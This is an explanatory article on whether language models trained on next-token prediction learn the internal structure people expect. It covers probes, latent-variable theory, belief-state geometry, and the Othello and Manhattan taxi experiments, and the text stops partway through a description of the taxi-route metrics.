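# Can a language model's learned internal structure diverge from human expectations, and does that call for alignment?

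## What does a language model learn when it learns to predict text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers choose the network's design, the text it trains on and the quantity that training should minimise, but they do not program in any grammar, geography or arithmetic. The model acquires whatever it has of these during training, in a form that nobody specified.

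When a language model plays decent chess, people tend to assume that it keeps track of a board, and when it adds two numbers, that it carries the one. These assumptions about how the model works can be wrong even when every move and sum is correct. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, try to find out where such assumptions are wrong. Whether a mismatch needs correcting is a separate question for alignment, the work of making a model act as its developers and users intend.

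### Training on the next token

Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary can hold 128,000 tokens (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). The model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the system draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

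Training uses text that already exists, so the right answer at each position is simply the token that comes next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text with T predictions it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

In words: look up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Count each word as one token and suppose the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

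| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.84. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 17, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10. An algorithm called gradient descent makes such improvements by repeatedly nudging every weight (the adjustable numbers in the network) in the direction that lowers the loss, across an enormous body of text.

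The formula doesn't refer to meaning, but Jurafsky and Martin list several kinds of knowledge that help a model predict text. A model that groups roses, dahlias and peonies together will be better at predicting "flowers" after a list of them. Some arithmetic helps it complete "The square root of 4 is", and knowing that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it complete a sentence that names the book's author. Many sentences like "The professor said that he" can also teach a model to associate professors with men. The loss falls whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token, whether or not anyone would want the model to have learned what raised that probability.

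This stage is called pretraining. Two shorter stages of fine-tuning usually follow. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, people mark one of two replies as better, and developers train the model to produce replies like the better one. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. Current systems also require a lot of other engineering, but in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes most of their intelligence to training a predictor on a very large corpus.

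### Activations and probes

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model maps each token to a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers that each compute new lists from the old ones, and converts the final result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular text are called its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes the input at some layer. Nobody labels these numbers, and according to Yu and colleagues, a single number does not straightforwardly match a feature that people would name.

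So researchers need instruments. The commonest is the probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen property off another model's representations. To test for grammatical tense, say, a researcher runs several thousand sentences through the language model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits a classifier of the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where *W* and *b* are what the probe learns, *g* turns the result into a prediction, and *ŷ* is its guess at "past" or "present". If the guesses are right on new sentences, information about tense is there in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, adds two cautions. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple, and high accuracy does not show that the model depends on the information. An older review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), points to another limit, which matters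 a good deal for this subject: the researcher has to choose the property beforehand. Probes are therefore much better at confirming a distinction that people expect than at turning up one that nobody has thought of.

### Why prediction creates structure

It is not obvious that guessing the next token should produce any orderly internal structure at all, and not just a vast table of which words follow which. The usual explanation starts from where text comes from. In the model of language set out by Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a writer first has an intention θ, which occurs with probability q(θ), and then produces a text *x* to express it, with probability q(x|θ). Readers see the text and never the intention, which makes θ a latent variable. The probability of a text is then a sum over everything the writer might have meant:

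$$q(x) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,q(x\mid\theta)$$

The same holds for what comes next. The best possible prediction averages over intentions, giving each the weight that the text so far supports:

$$q(\text{next}\mid x) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta\mid x)\,q(\text{next}\mid x,\theta)$$

An invented example shows how inferring a writer's topic improves prediction. Suppose that after "The bank was" there is a 0.2 chance that the writer is describing a river trip and a 0.8 chance that the topic is money. The next word is "muddy" with probability 0.3 in the river text and 0.001 in the money text, so the best prediction for "muddy" is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 0.06. Now put "We tied up the boat" in front, a sentence 100 times more likely in the river text. The probability of a river trip rises from 0.2 to about 0.96, and the probability of "muddy" rises to about 0.29. If the next word is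 "muddy", a predictor that doesn't use the first sentence has a loss of 2.8 on it, and one that does has a loss of 1.2. Over a whole corpus, a model that lowers its loss far enough has to behave as if it were inferring what the writer is describing.

Jiang makes this precise for an ideal model, one that has matched the true distribution of text. If a prompt fits only one intention, such a model continues it exactly as a writer with that intention would. If the prompt leaves a probability of up to ε for other intentions, the model's probabilities are off by at most ε. Worked examples in the prompt tighten this bound. With an instruction, *m* examples and a new case, each with ambiguity no greater than ε, the bound becomes ε to the power *m* + 2. At ε = 0.3, that is 0.09 with no examples and about 0.008 with two. Jiang also trained a small GPT-style model on artificial languages with six intentions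 and eighteen letters, and its distribution quickly approached the true one as the training data grew. But the guarantee holds only for a large enough model trained on unlimited text, and Jiang concedes that the gap can be arbitrarily large for small models.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) tries to explain how GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody had trained it on lists of that sort. The paper proposes that documents have latent concepts, such as the format of a Wikipedia biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. To continue a biography coherently, a model has to infer that it is in one, and it can use the same kind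 of inference to continue the list.

A prompt made of examples doesn't quite match the training text, because in a real biography "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the concept, given enough examples, when each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format destroys. Their proof assumes that the concept was among those behind the training text, that the model has fitted that text's distribution exactly, and that a fairly simple random process (a hidden Markov model) generated the documents. On a small synthetic dataset built to match these assumptions, models did learn from examples in the prompt, and the latent concepts in the training data were crucial to this. Larger models also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, a result the theory doesn't cover,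 so models with equal loss had not necessarily learned the same thing.

Later evidence on this account is mixed. In the controlled experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap between a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) and the ideal Bayesian predictor generally shrank with more training prompts and longer contexts. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecast should not drift merely because it has generated more data from its own forecasts. The models' forecasts did drift. The account still seems sound as an explanation of why prediction rewards structure, but it is less convincing as a literal description of what a large model computes.

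Even where the Bayesian view holds, it also leaves much open about what the model has learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the view as a claim that the model approximates the mapping from input to output that Bayes' rule would give. This claim is only about outputs, so a model could satisfy it without containing anything like a list of intentions with a probability for each. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives a link between representations and human-interpretable concepts, but only under further conditions. The intentions are themselves an assumption, and Jiang admits that nobody knows the full set of them, so people who name the concepts a model "must" have learned are guessing.

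### What counts as divergence

A model's latent structure is the set of distinctions, groupings and relations that its representations encode. The model learns these from data, and nobody specifies them. The expected structure is the set of concepts, rules or states that people assume the model uses for a task. The two diverge when they differ in what the model distinguishes, how it organises those distinctions, or how it uses them.

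A model's representations can fail to separate inputs that differ in a way people think relevant, or can separate inputs that people treat as the same. Human languages differ in a similar way. English uses "uncle" for both a mother's brother and a father's brother, while many languages have a different word for each. Whether English seems to lack a distinction or the other language seems to have an extra one depends on which language a person speaks.

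Two people can make the same distinctions but organise them differently. A cook and a botanist can both tell tomatoes, cucumbers, apples and carrots apart, but the botanist groups tomatoes and cucumbers with apples, as fruits, while the cook groups them with carrots, as vegetables.

A language model can encode information without using it. Similarly, a driver who matches the speed of the surrounding traffic may be able to tell you the speed limit, but changing the sign would not change how fast they drive.

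A model can encode the structure a person would expect but rely more on something else. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. A person would expect such a model to keep count of how deeply the brackets are nested, and probes did find depth in the activations. But when the researchers removed the directions that the probes had used for depth and distance, the models' behaviour hardly changed. It depended more on a kind of lookup, in which each closing bracket drew information almost entirely from the most recent bracket still open. Probes alone would have wrongly suggested that the models relied mainly on the depth count.

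The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe that sorts statements into true and false, and tested which of the model's internal features affected its answers. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected the answers. Features chosen for both their match and how strongly they were active flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features chosen for their match alone. So what the probe detected only partly overlapped with what drove the answers.

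A claim that a model's internal structure diverges from human expectations is incomplete unless it specifies which expectations. A linguist and a casual user may assume quite different things about how a model handles a sentence, and the same model can match one person's assumptions but not the other's.

A model's failure doesn't by itself show that its internal structure diverges from human expectations. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia may have ordinary concepts of city, country and capital but have one fact wrong. A model that can't multiply two four-digit numbers may lack the ability because nothing in its activations represents the product. Lack of ability can overlap with a missing distinction, but divergence also occurs when a model performs perfectly, as it could with the brackets.

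A probe can sometimes help to show whether a model answered wrongly because it lacked the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's final layer, using trials on which the model had picked the wrong answer. In one condition the probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with 0.02 for guessing among about fifty candidates. So on many of those trials, the model had the information but still gave the wrong answer.

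Having bad goals is different from having different concepts. A swindler has much the same concepts of money, trust and signature as the victim, and the fraud depends on those shared concepts.

### Two meanings of alignment

The swindler example also illustrates an ambiguity in the word "alignment". Representational alignment is how closely the relations among a model's representations match those among human representations. One way to estimate it is to compare which items people and models treat as similar. "Alignment" alone refers to a model's behavior. Jurafsky and Martin use it in this sense for the last stage of training, which aims to make the model as helpful as possible and less harmful.

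Their example of that stage happens to show representational alignment without the other kind. A user asks how to embezzle money. Human raters accept a reply that refuses because embezzlement is a felony, and reject one that begins with fake expense reports. Writing the rejected reply requires at least as good a grasp of embezzlement as writing the refusal does, so a model that gives it shares the human concept but does not act as its developers intend.

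On Jiang's account, pretraining alone would leave a model in that state because its reply depends on which intentions tend to follow the intention behind the prompt, and in human writing some of those are harmful. Ideally, fine-tuning would change only how often each intention follows, not how the model turns it into fluent text. Jiang adds that no one knows how to do this cleanly, since the intentions are unknown.

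For the opposite case, imagine a code editor whose model closes every bracket correctly by looking up the last one still open, without tracking how deeply the brackets are nested. A programmer who assumed it was counting brackets would be wrong about how it works but would have no reason to complain, because the model does what its developers and users want.

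## How can a model predict text well without learning the structure people expect?

The loss depends only on next-token probabilities, so a distinction that seldom changes the next token has little effect on the loss, however basic it may seem to people. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one counts brackets and the other looks them up. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when good prediction forces a model to learn the structure behind its data.

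### Exact and nearly exact prediction

The cleanest results concern worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. A board game is one. Each position is a state, each legal move leads to exactly one new position, and some moves are illegal. Computer scientists call such a system a deterministic finite automaton. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ask when a model trained on sequences of moves has recovered the automaton behind them. Write L^W(q) for the set of continuations that are legal from state *q* in world *W*, and L^m(s) for the set that model *m* can generate after a sequence *s*. The model recovers the world if

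$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)\quad\text{for every state } q \text{ and every sequence } s \text{ that leads to } q$$

They prove that this holds if and only if the model's next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after any legal sequence it gives some probability to every legal move and none to any illegal one. A continuation is legal if each move in it is legal when it is made, so a model that correctly predicts which moves are legal at every step also gets every continuation right.

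A model can make nearly exact predictions without coming close to recovering the structure of the world it models. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and *n* rows. Nobody wins, and play continues until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

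A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its move is certain to be legal unless some column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, and the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. The model therefore looks almost perfect on the usual test, which counts how often the predicted move is legal.

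The cross-entropy loss is hardly more informative. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the guesser's loss is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats per move (a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms). The first column typically fills about 300 moves before the end of a 7,000-move game, so by a rough calculation, a predictor that tracked the board perfectly would average only about 0.02 nats less than the guesser.

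### When two states come apart

The trouble is that two different positions can allow the same moves for a long time. A classic result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, guarantees that they can't do so forever. In an automaton with no duplicate states, any two states differ in at least one continuation, which is legal from one of them and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to define two sets. The Myhill-Nerode interior of a pair of states contains the continuations that are legal from both:

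$$\text{Interior}(q_1,q_2) = L^W(q_1)\cap L^W(q_2)$$

The boundary contains the shortest continuations that tell the states apart. Each is legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂, and stays in the interior until its last move:

$$\text{Boundary}(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k \in L^W(q_1)\setminus L^W(q_2) : a_1\dots a_j \in \text{Interior}(q_1,q_2)\ \text{for all } j<k\}$$

Suppose the third column has room for three more disks on board A and two more on board B, and the boards are otherwise the same, with plenty of room in the other columns. Dropping two disks into the third column is legal on both boards, so that continuation is in the interior. Dropping three is legal only on A, so it is in the boundary. The sequence 3, 1, 3, 3, which also drops a disk into the first column, is in the boundary too. A test has to look at least three moves ahead to separate the two boards.

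Vafa and colleagues measure how often a model merges different states and how often it splits a single state by treating two routes to it as if they led to different places. The uniform guesser treats all sequences alike, so it never splits a state, but it also finds none of the boundary between any two boards.

Ordinary text has many long stretches that don't depend on facts that matter later. Two detective stories may differ only in whether the butler has a key to the study, and for several chapters the same sentences would fit either story. A model that didn't keep track of the key would predict those chapters just as well, and its predictions would get worse only when someone tried the door.

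Text does not otherwise closely resemble the automaton. Almost any word can follow any other, and softmax gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues have to count a token as allowed only if its probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.01. They name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. It limits their guarantee of recovery more than their warning about nearly exact prediction, because the guarantee requires exact prediction, which no language model achieves on text, while the warning requires only that some distinctions rarely affect the next token, which is surely true of text.

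What might a model learn in place of the full state? Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose that it may sort sequences by what is allowed next. If φ(x) is the state that sequence *x* leads to, their next-token coarsening κ merges states according to the rule

$$\kappa(x)=\kappa(x') \iff \text{NextTokens}(\varphi(x)) = \text{NextTokens}(\varphi(x'))$$

In cumulative Connect-4, this merging preserves only which columns are full. With 1,000 rows, it reduces about 10²¹ boards to 128 classes. Tests on models trained on the board game Othello suggest that real networks do something similar.

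A perfect predictor can't track only the merged classes, because the current class and the next move don't always determine the next class. Someone who knows only that no column is full can't tell whether the next disk will fill one. To be right every time, a predictor has to count disks, so exact prediction requires the full state. But a predictor that began counting only when a column was nearly full would be wrong so rarely that its errors would barely raise its loss.

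### What a rare distinction is worth

Suppose a distinction matters for one token in 10,000, and a model that makes it has a loss 2 nats lower on those tokens. This makes the probability of the right token about seven times higher, but lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.0002 nats. For a model with a perplexity of 17, the perplexity would fall to 16.997. A cruder habit, such as guessing slightly better where commas go, might lower the loss by only 0.05 nats, but on one token in ten. That would lower the average loss by 0.005 nats, 25 times as much.

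Other things being equal, a model learns to predict commas before it learns a rare distinction, because gradient descent follows the slope of the average loss and commas affect that average much more. A distinction that matters for one token in ten thousand would still matter a billion times in a corpus of ten trillion tokens, so a large model trained for long enough could well learn it later. At any given point in training, or any given model size, the missing structure should mostly be structure that rarely affects the next token.

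But some structures are easier for a network to represent than others. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial sequences in which every token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Nothing about a token revealed that it had parts. A model could track the joint state of all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 2 dimensions each and 10 in total. When the processes were independent, both options predicted equally well, but the trained models used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

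In the more telling experiment, the processes depended on one another, so tracking them separately lost useful information. The models still represented them separately for some time, and only gradually added the dimensions needed for better prediction. Early in training, then, a model may represent two things as unrelated even though they are connected in its data. An already low loss does not show that the model has learned the connection.

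### The case for recovery

There is also serious theory on the other side, according to which next-token prediction recovers the hidden causes of text quite faithfully. Liu and colleagues model text as the product of discrete concepts *c*, such as topic or sentiment, which may depend on each other in any way. Let f(x) be the model's final representation of the context *x*, and let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be all the possible combinations of concept values. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

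$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)]_i + b$$

The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability of each combination of concepts, given the text so far. *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. The representation would therefore encode, in linear form, what an ideal reader would believe about the concepts. This would explain why simple probes work so often, and why the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those of "king" and "queen", since mainly one concept changes in both pairs.

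The result depends on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold for real text and models? |
|---|---|
| The model has matched the true distribution of text | No, only approximately |
| Enough tokens have output vectors that point in independent directions | Almost certainly, because vocabularies are far larger than representations |
| The context and the next token together nearly determine the concepts | Plausible for topic or language, doubtful for irony or a writer's motives |
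| Swapping one token for another changes the odds of the concepts only slightly | Unclear; "goalkeeper" and "parliament" differ a lot, but the proof needs only a few thousand suitable tokens |

Even if all of these held, the theorem would not guarantee that someone could recover the ideal reader's beliefs from the representation. Forty yes-or-no concepts have about a trillion combinations. A linear map from a trillion numbers, one for each combination, to the perhaps few thousand in a representation generally loses information. As with Jiang's intentions, the proof also doesn't ensure that the concepts are the ones people would name.

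Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on real models, including Llama 2 and Pythia, using 27 sets of word pairs, with the words in each pair differing in a single concept. For each concept, they computed the direction in which the representations differ and trained a classifier to detect the concept. Each direction aligned with the classifier for its own concept and much less with the others, as the theory predicts. But these concepts come from a standard test of word analogies and are common and simple, so we would expect a model to learn them early under either theory.

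More direct evidence comes from work on belief states. Imagine a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. The observer's belief state is the probability of each possibility, and it changes with every symbol. If η is the list of current probabilities and T^(x) the matrix of chances that the machine prints *x* while moving from one state to another, the new belief after seeing *x* is

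$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to one again. Compare an observer who has read "01" with one who has read "10":

| Symbols read | What the observer can infer | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random bit comes next | 1/2 | 1 |
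| 10 | The 0 or the 1 of the cycle comes next, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The two observers make the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the one after. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same and couldn't look back at what it had read would do worse one step later. This proves that a recurrent network, which carries forward only a running summary, needs information about the entire future to predict the next token optimally. The proof doesn't directly apply to a transformer, which can look back at all the earlier tokens.

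Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore tested this experimentally in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. In one case, the data was a sequence of three-bit groups, each with two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. After training a transformer on the sequences, the researchers fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal beliefs. Distances between belief states in the network closely tracked the distances between the ideal ones (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). Differences in next-token probabilities accounted for them much less well (R² of 0.31). The transformer was distinguishing the sort of states that a model tracking only next-token probabilities would merge. The whole pattern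 appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

This result is compatible with the Connect-4 example. In the three-bit process, a confused belief spoils a prediction within a few tokens, and this happens constantly. In the tall grid, a miscount may not matter for thousands of moves. The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had between three and five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens, which leaves little room for distinctions that rarely matter. They acknowledge that for natural language the space of beliefs would have more dimensions than the network, so any such representation would have to be compressed, and they leave open what the compression would discard. The loss arithmetic suggests that it would discard the distinctions that least often improve predictions.

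Even in simple settings, a model's internal structure can differ from an ideal observer's beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the intermediate layers of transformers contain patterns related to those beliefs but distinct from them.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried something closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on only the resulting text. Linear probes on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5%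 for chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. Probes also partly recovered the ideal observer's beliefs, with an R² of 0.49.

The model had also learned the ring, but only faintly. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight states, the true one fitted the model's representations best. But after Jerpelea removed the effect of recently active neighbours, the ring did not appear in the two main directions of variation. Jerpelea's explanation is that the planted variable supplied only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so the model used most of its representation for other features of the text. That is still hundreds of times the 0.0002 nats in the example above. If a variable that affects every token leaves such a faint trace, one that matters once in 10,000 tokens might leave no detectable trace, at least in a model of this size.

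Real training corpora also mix many sources, from novels to machine-generated logs, so a model has to infer both which source it is reading and the state of that source. Ray, Riechers and Shai extend the theory to such mixtures in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*. In a transformer's activations, they recovered a separate component for each source, which grew or shrank with the evidence in the context.

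### Same outputs, different insides

Even if low loss guarantees that a model has the right information, the model could organise that information in more than one way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without the linear belief geometry their trained networks had. So perfect prediction doesn't require that geometry, even if gradient descent tends to produce it.

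There is a well-known theorem that limits how different two models with identical outputs can be. Many models, including GPT-style ones, compute the probability of token *y* after context *x* as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

where f(x) is the final representation of the context and g(y) is a learned output vector for the token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every context and token, and the output vectors are varied enough, then the final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch. Anything that a linear probe could read from one model, it could read from the other.

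*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) shows that the guarantee fails when two models' probabilities match almost exactly rather than exactly. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. This measure gives very little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of 0.999 after "The capital of France is". One gives "Lyon" 0.0009 and "banana" 0.0001, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The divergence is less than 0.002 nats, although only the first model seems to have grouped Paris with other French cities.

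Nielsen and colleagues prove this idea formally. They take a model whose representations form clusters, one for each likely output, and build a second model by rearranging the clusters along with their output vectors. They then lengthen the output vectors in both models, which makes every prediction more confident without changing the representations. In a numerical example, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew. A standard measure of linear similarity, which would be 1 for equivalent representations, stayed at about 0.001. Two models can therefore have arbitrarily similar outputs while their representations remain almost entirely dissimilar.

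Trained image classifiers give a more limited example than the construction does. When the researchers trained them repeatedly, one run placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, though the two had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). The divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, which is not small, so the example shows only that equally good models can be organised differently. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations. The researchers also prove that closeness under a stricter measure, which also compares log-probabilities for unlikely outputs, guarantees similar representations. However, the bound is very demanding. For a representation of 4,000 numbers, it rules nothing out unless the distance is below 1/8,000.

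They expect language models to be susceptible to the same problem, since often only a few next tokens are plausible. These results all concern the final layer. No comparable theorem covers the earlier layers, where most of the computation takes place, even when outputs are identical.

Whether two representations count as different also depends on the question. Rotating or stretching a representation doesn't affect whether a linear probe could find a concept in it, but stretching changes the angles between concepts, which matters if the question is about those angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the popular claim that models represent concepts linearly is a family of claims, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Under one formal version of that claim, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that a model's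 representations break down into basic features in only one way, and reports promising tests on two large embedding models. This would settle which features a given model has, but not whether another model, or a person, has the same ones.

### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of networks with identical outputs but different internal structure. Each small network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it can do. The activity of each internal unit also forms a picture, so we can see how the network builds up the result.

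One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the networks that produced them. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the picture, and the copy looks the same as the original.

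The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the internal pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. When the researchers changed a single weight in the evolved network, the mouth might open or the skull might wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the copy, every such change distorted the picture in some meaningless way. The researchers also examined combinations of units in the copy and found similar disorder.

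They call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information that belongs together, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the face, is split into disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that networks trained towards a fixed objective, including large language models, tend to develop such representations. They suspect that this is partly due to the order of learning. The images from which the skull evolved were symmetrical before they looked like faces. A language model, however, is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for use in calculus.

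Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time instead of nine. They take this as a sign that the model has separate adding mechanisms for different objects, although one shared mechanism that received a wrong number would produce the same mistake. GPT-4 no longer made the error. As they point out, it may have come to use a single method, or its separate methods may have covered more cases, and nobody could tell which from the outputs alone.

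The skull may also be a poor guide to language models. A network that draws one picture gains nothing by using the same method for both halves of a face, since it can fit each half separately and is never trained on another face. A language model is trained on addition in many contexts, and a single method that worked for all of them would free up capacity for other things. The transformers with five hidden processes did organise their representations into cleanly separate parts without being told to, although their data was artificial and contained such parts. Kumar and colleagues suggest an experiment, not yet run when they wrote, that would bear on this directly. A network would be trained to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, to see whether at some point it begins to represent them all as symmetrical.

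## What do tests show when the true structure is known?

Researchers can write down every state and rule of a board game or street grid, train a network only on sequences of moves, and compare what it learns with the true structure. Early results were encouraging, but those from stricter tests have been more mixed.

### The Othello board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The lists gave only the square played on each move, so the network never received the state of the board. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*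 (2025).

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Non-linear probes succeeded, but linear ones did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations to match an altered board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. So the network was using this information to predict moves, at least in the cases they tried.

The linear probes did poorly because the researchers had trained them on the wrong labels. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than by color. With these labels a linear probe works, and a simple linear edit changes the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds even on a network with one layer. The labels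 make sense because the network has to predict both players' moves, and labeling discs this way lets the same rule apply on every turn. The divergence is mild, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, but it misled the first researchers about how the network stored the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the board layout.

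### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues used a larger world, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They combined it with the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions. The three training sets used the shortest route for each ride, shortest routes under randomly simulated traffic, and random walks.

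The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time when given pairs of intersections it had not seen in training. All three models also did well on the two usual tests, which check whether the model's top choice is a legal turn and whether a probe can read the current intersection. Their results on the researchers' own measures were much more mixed.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
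|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To measure compression, the researchers pick two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. They have the model generate 30 continuations of one route. The pair passes if the model gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 0.01 after the other route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

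The distinction scores use routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model correctly accepts after the one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after only one route that are in fact valid after only that route.

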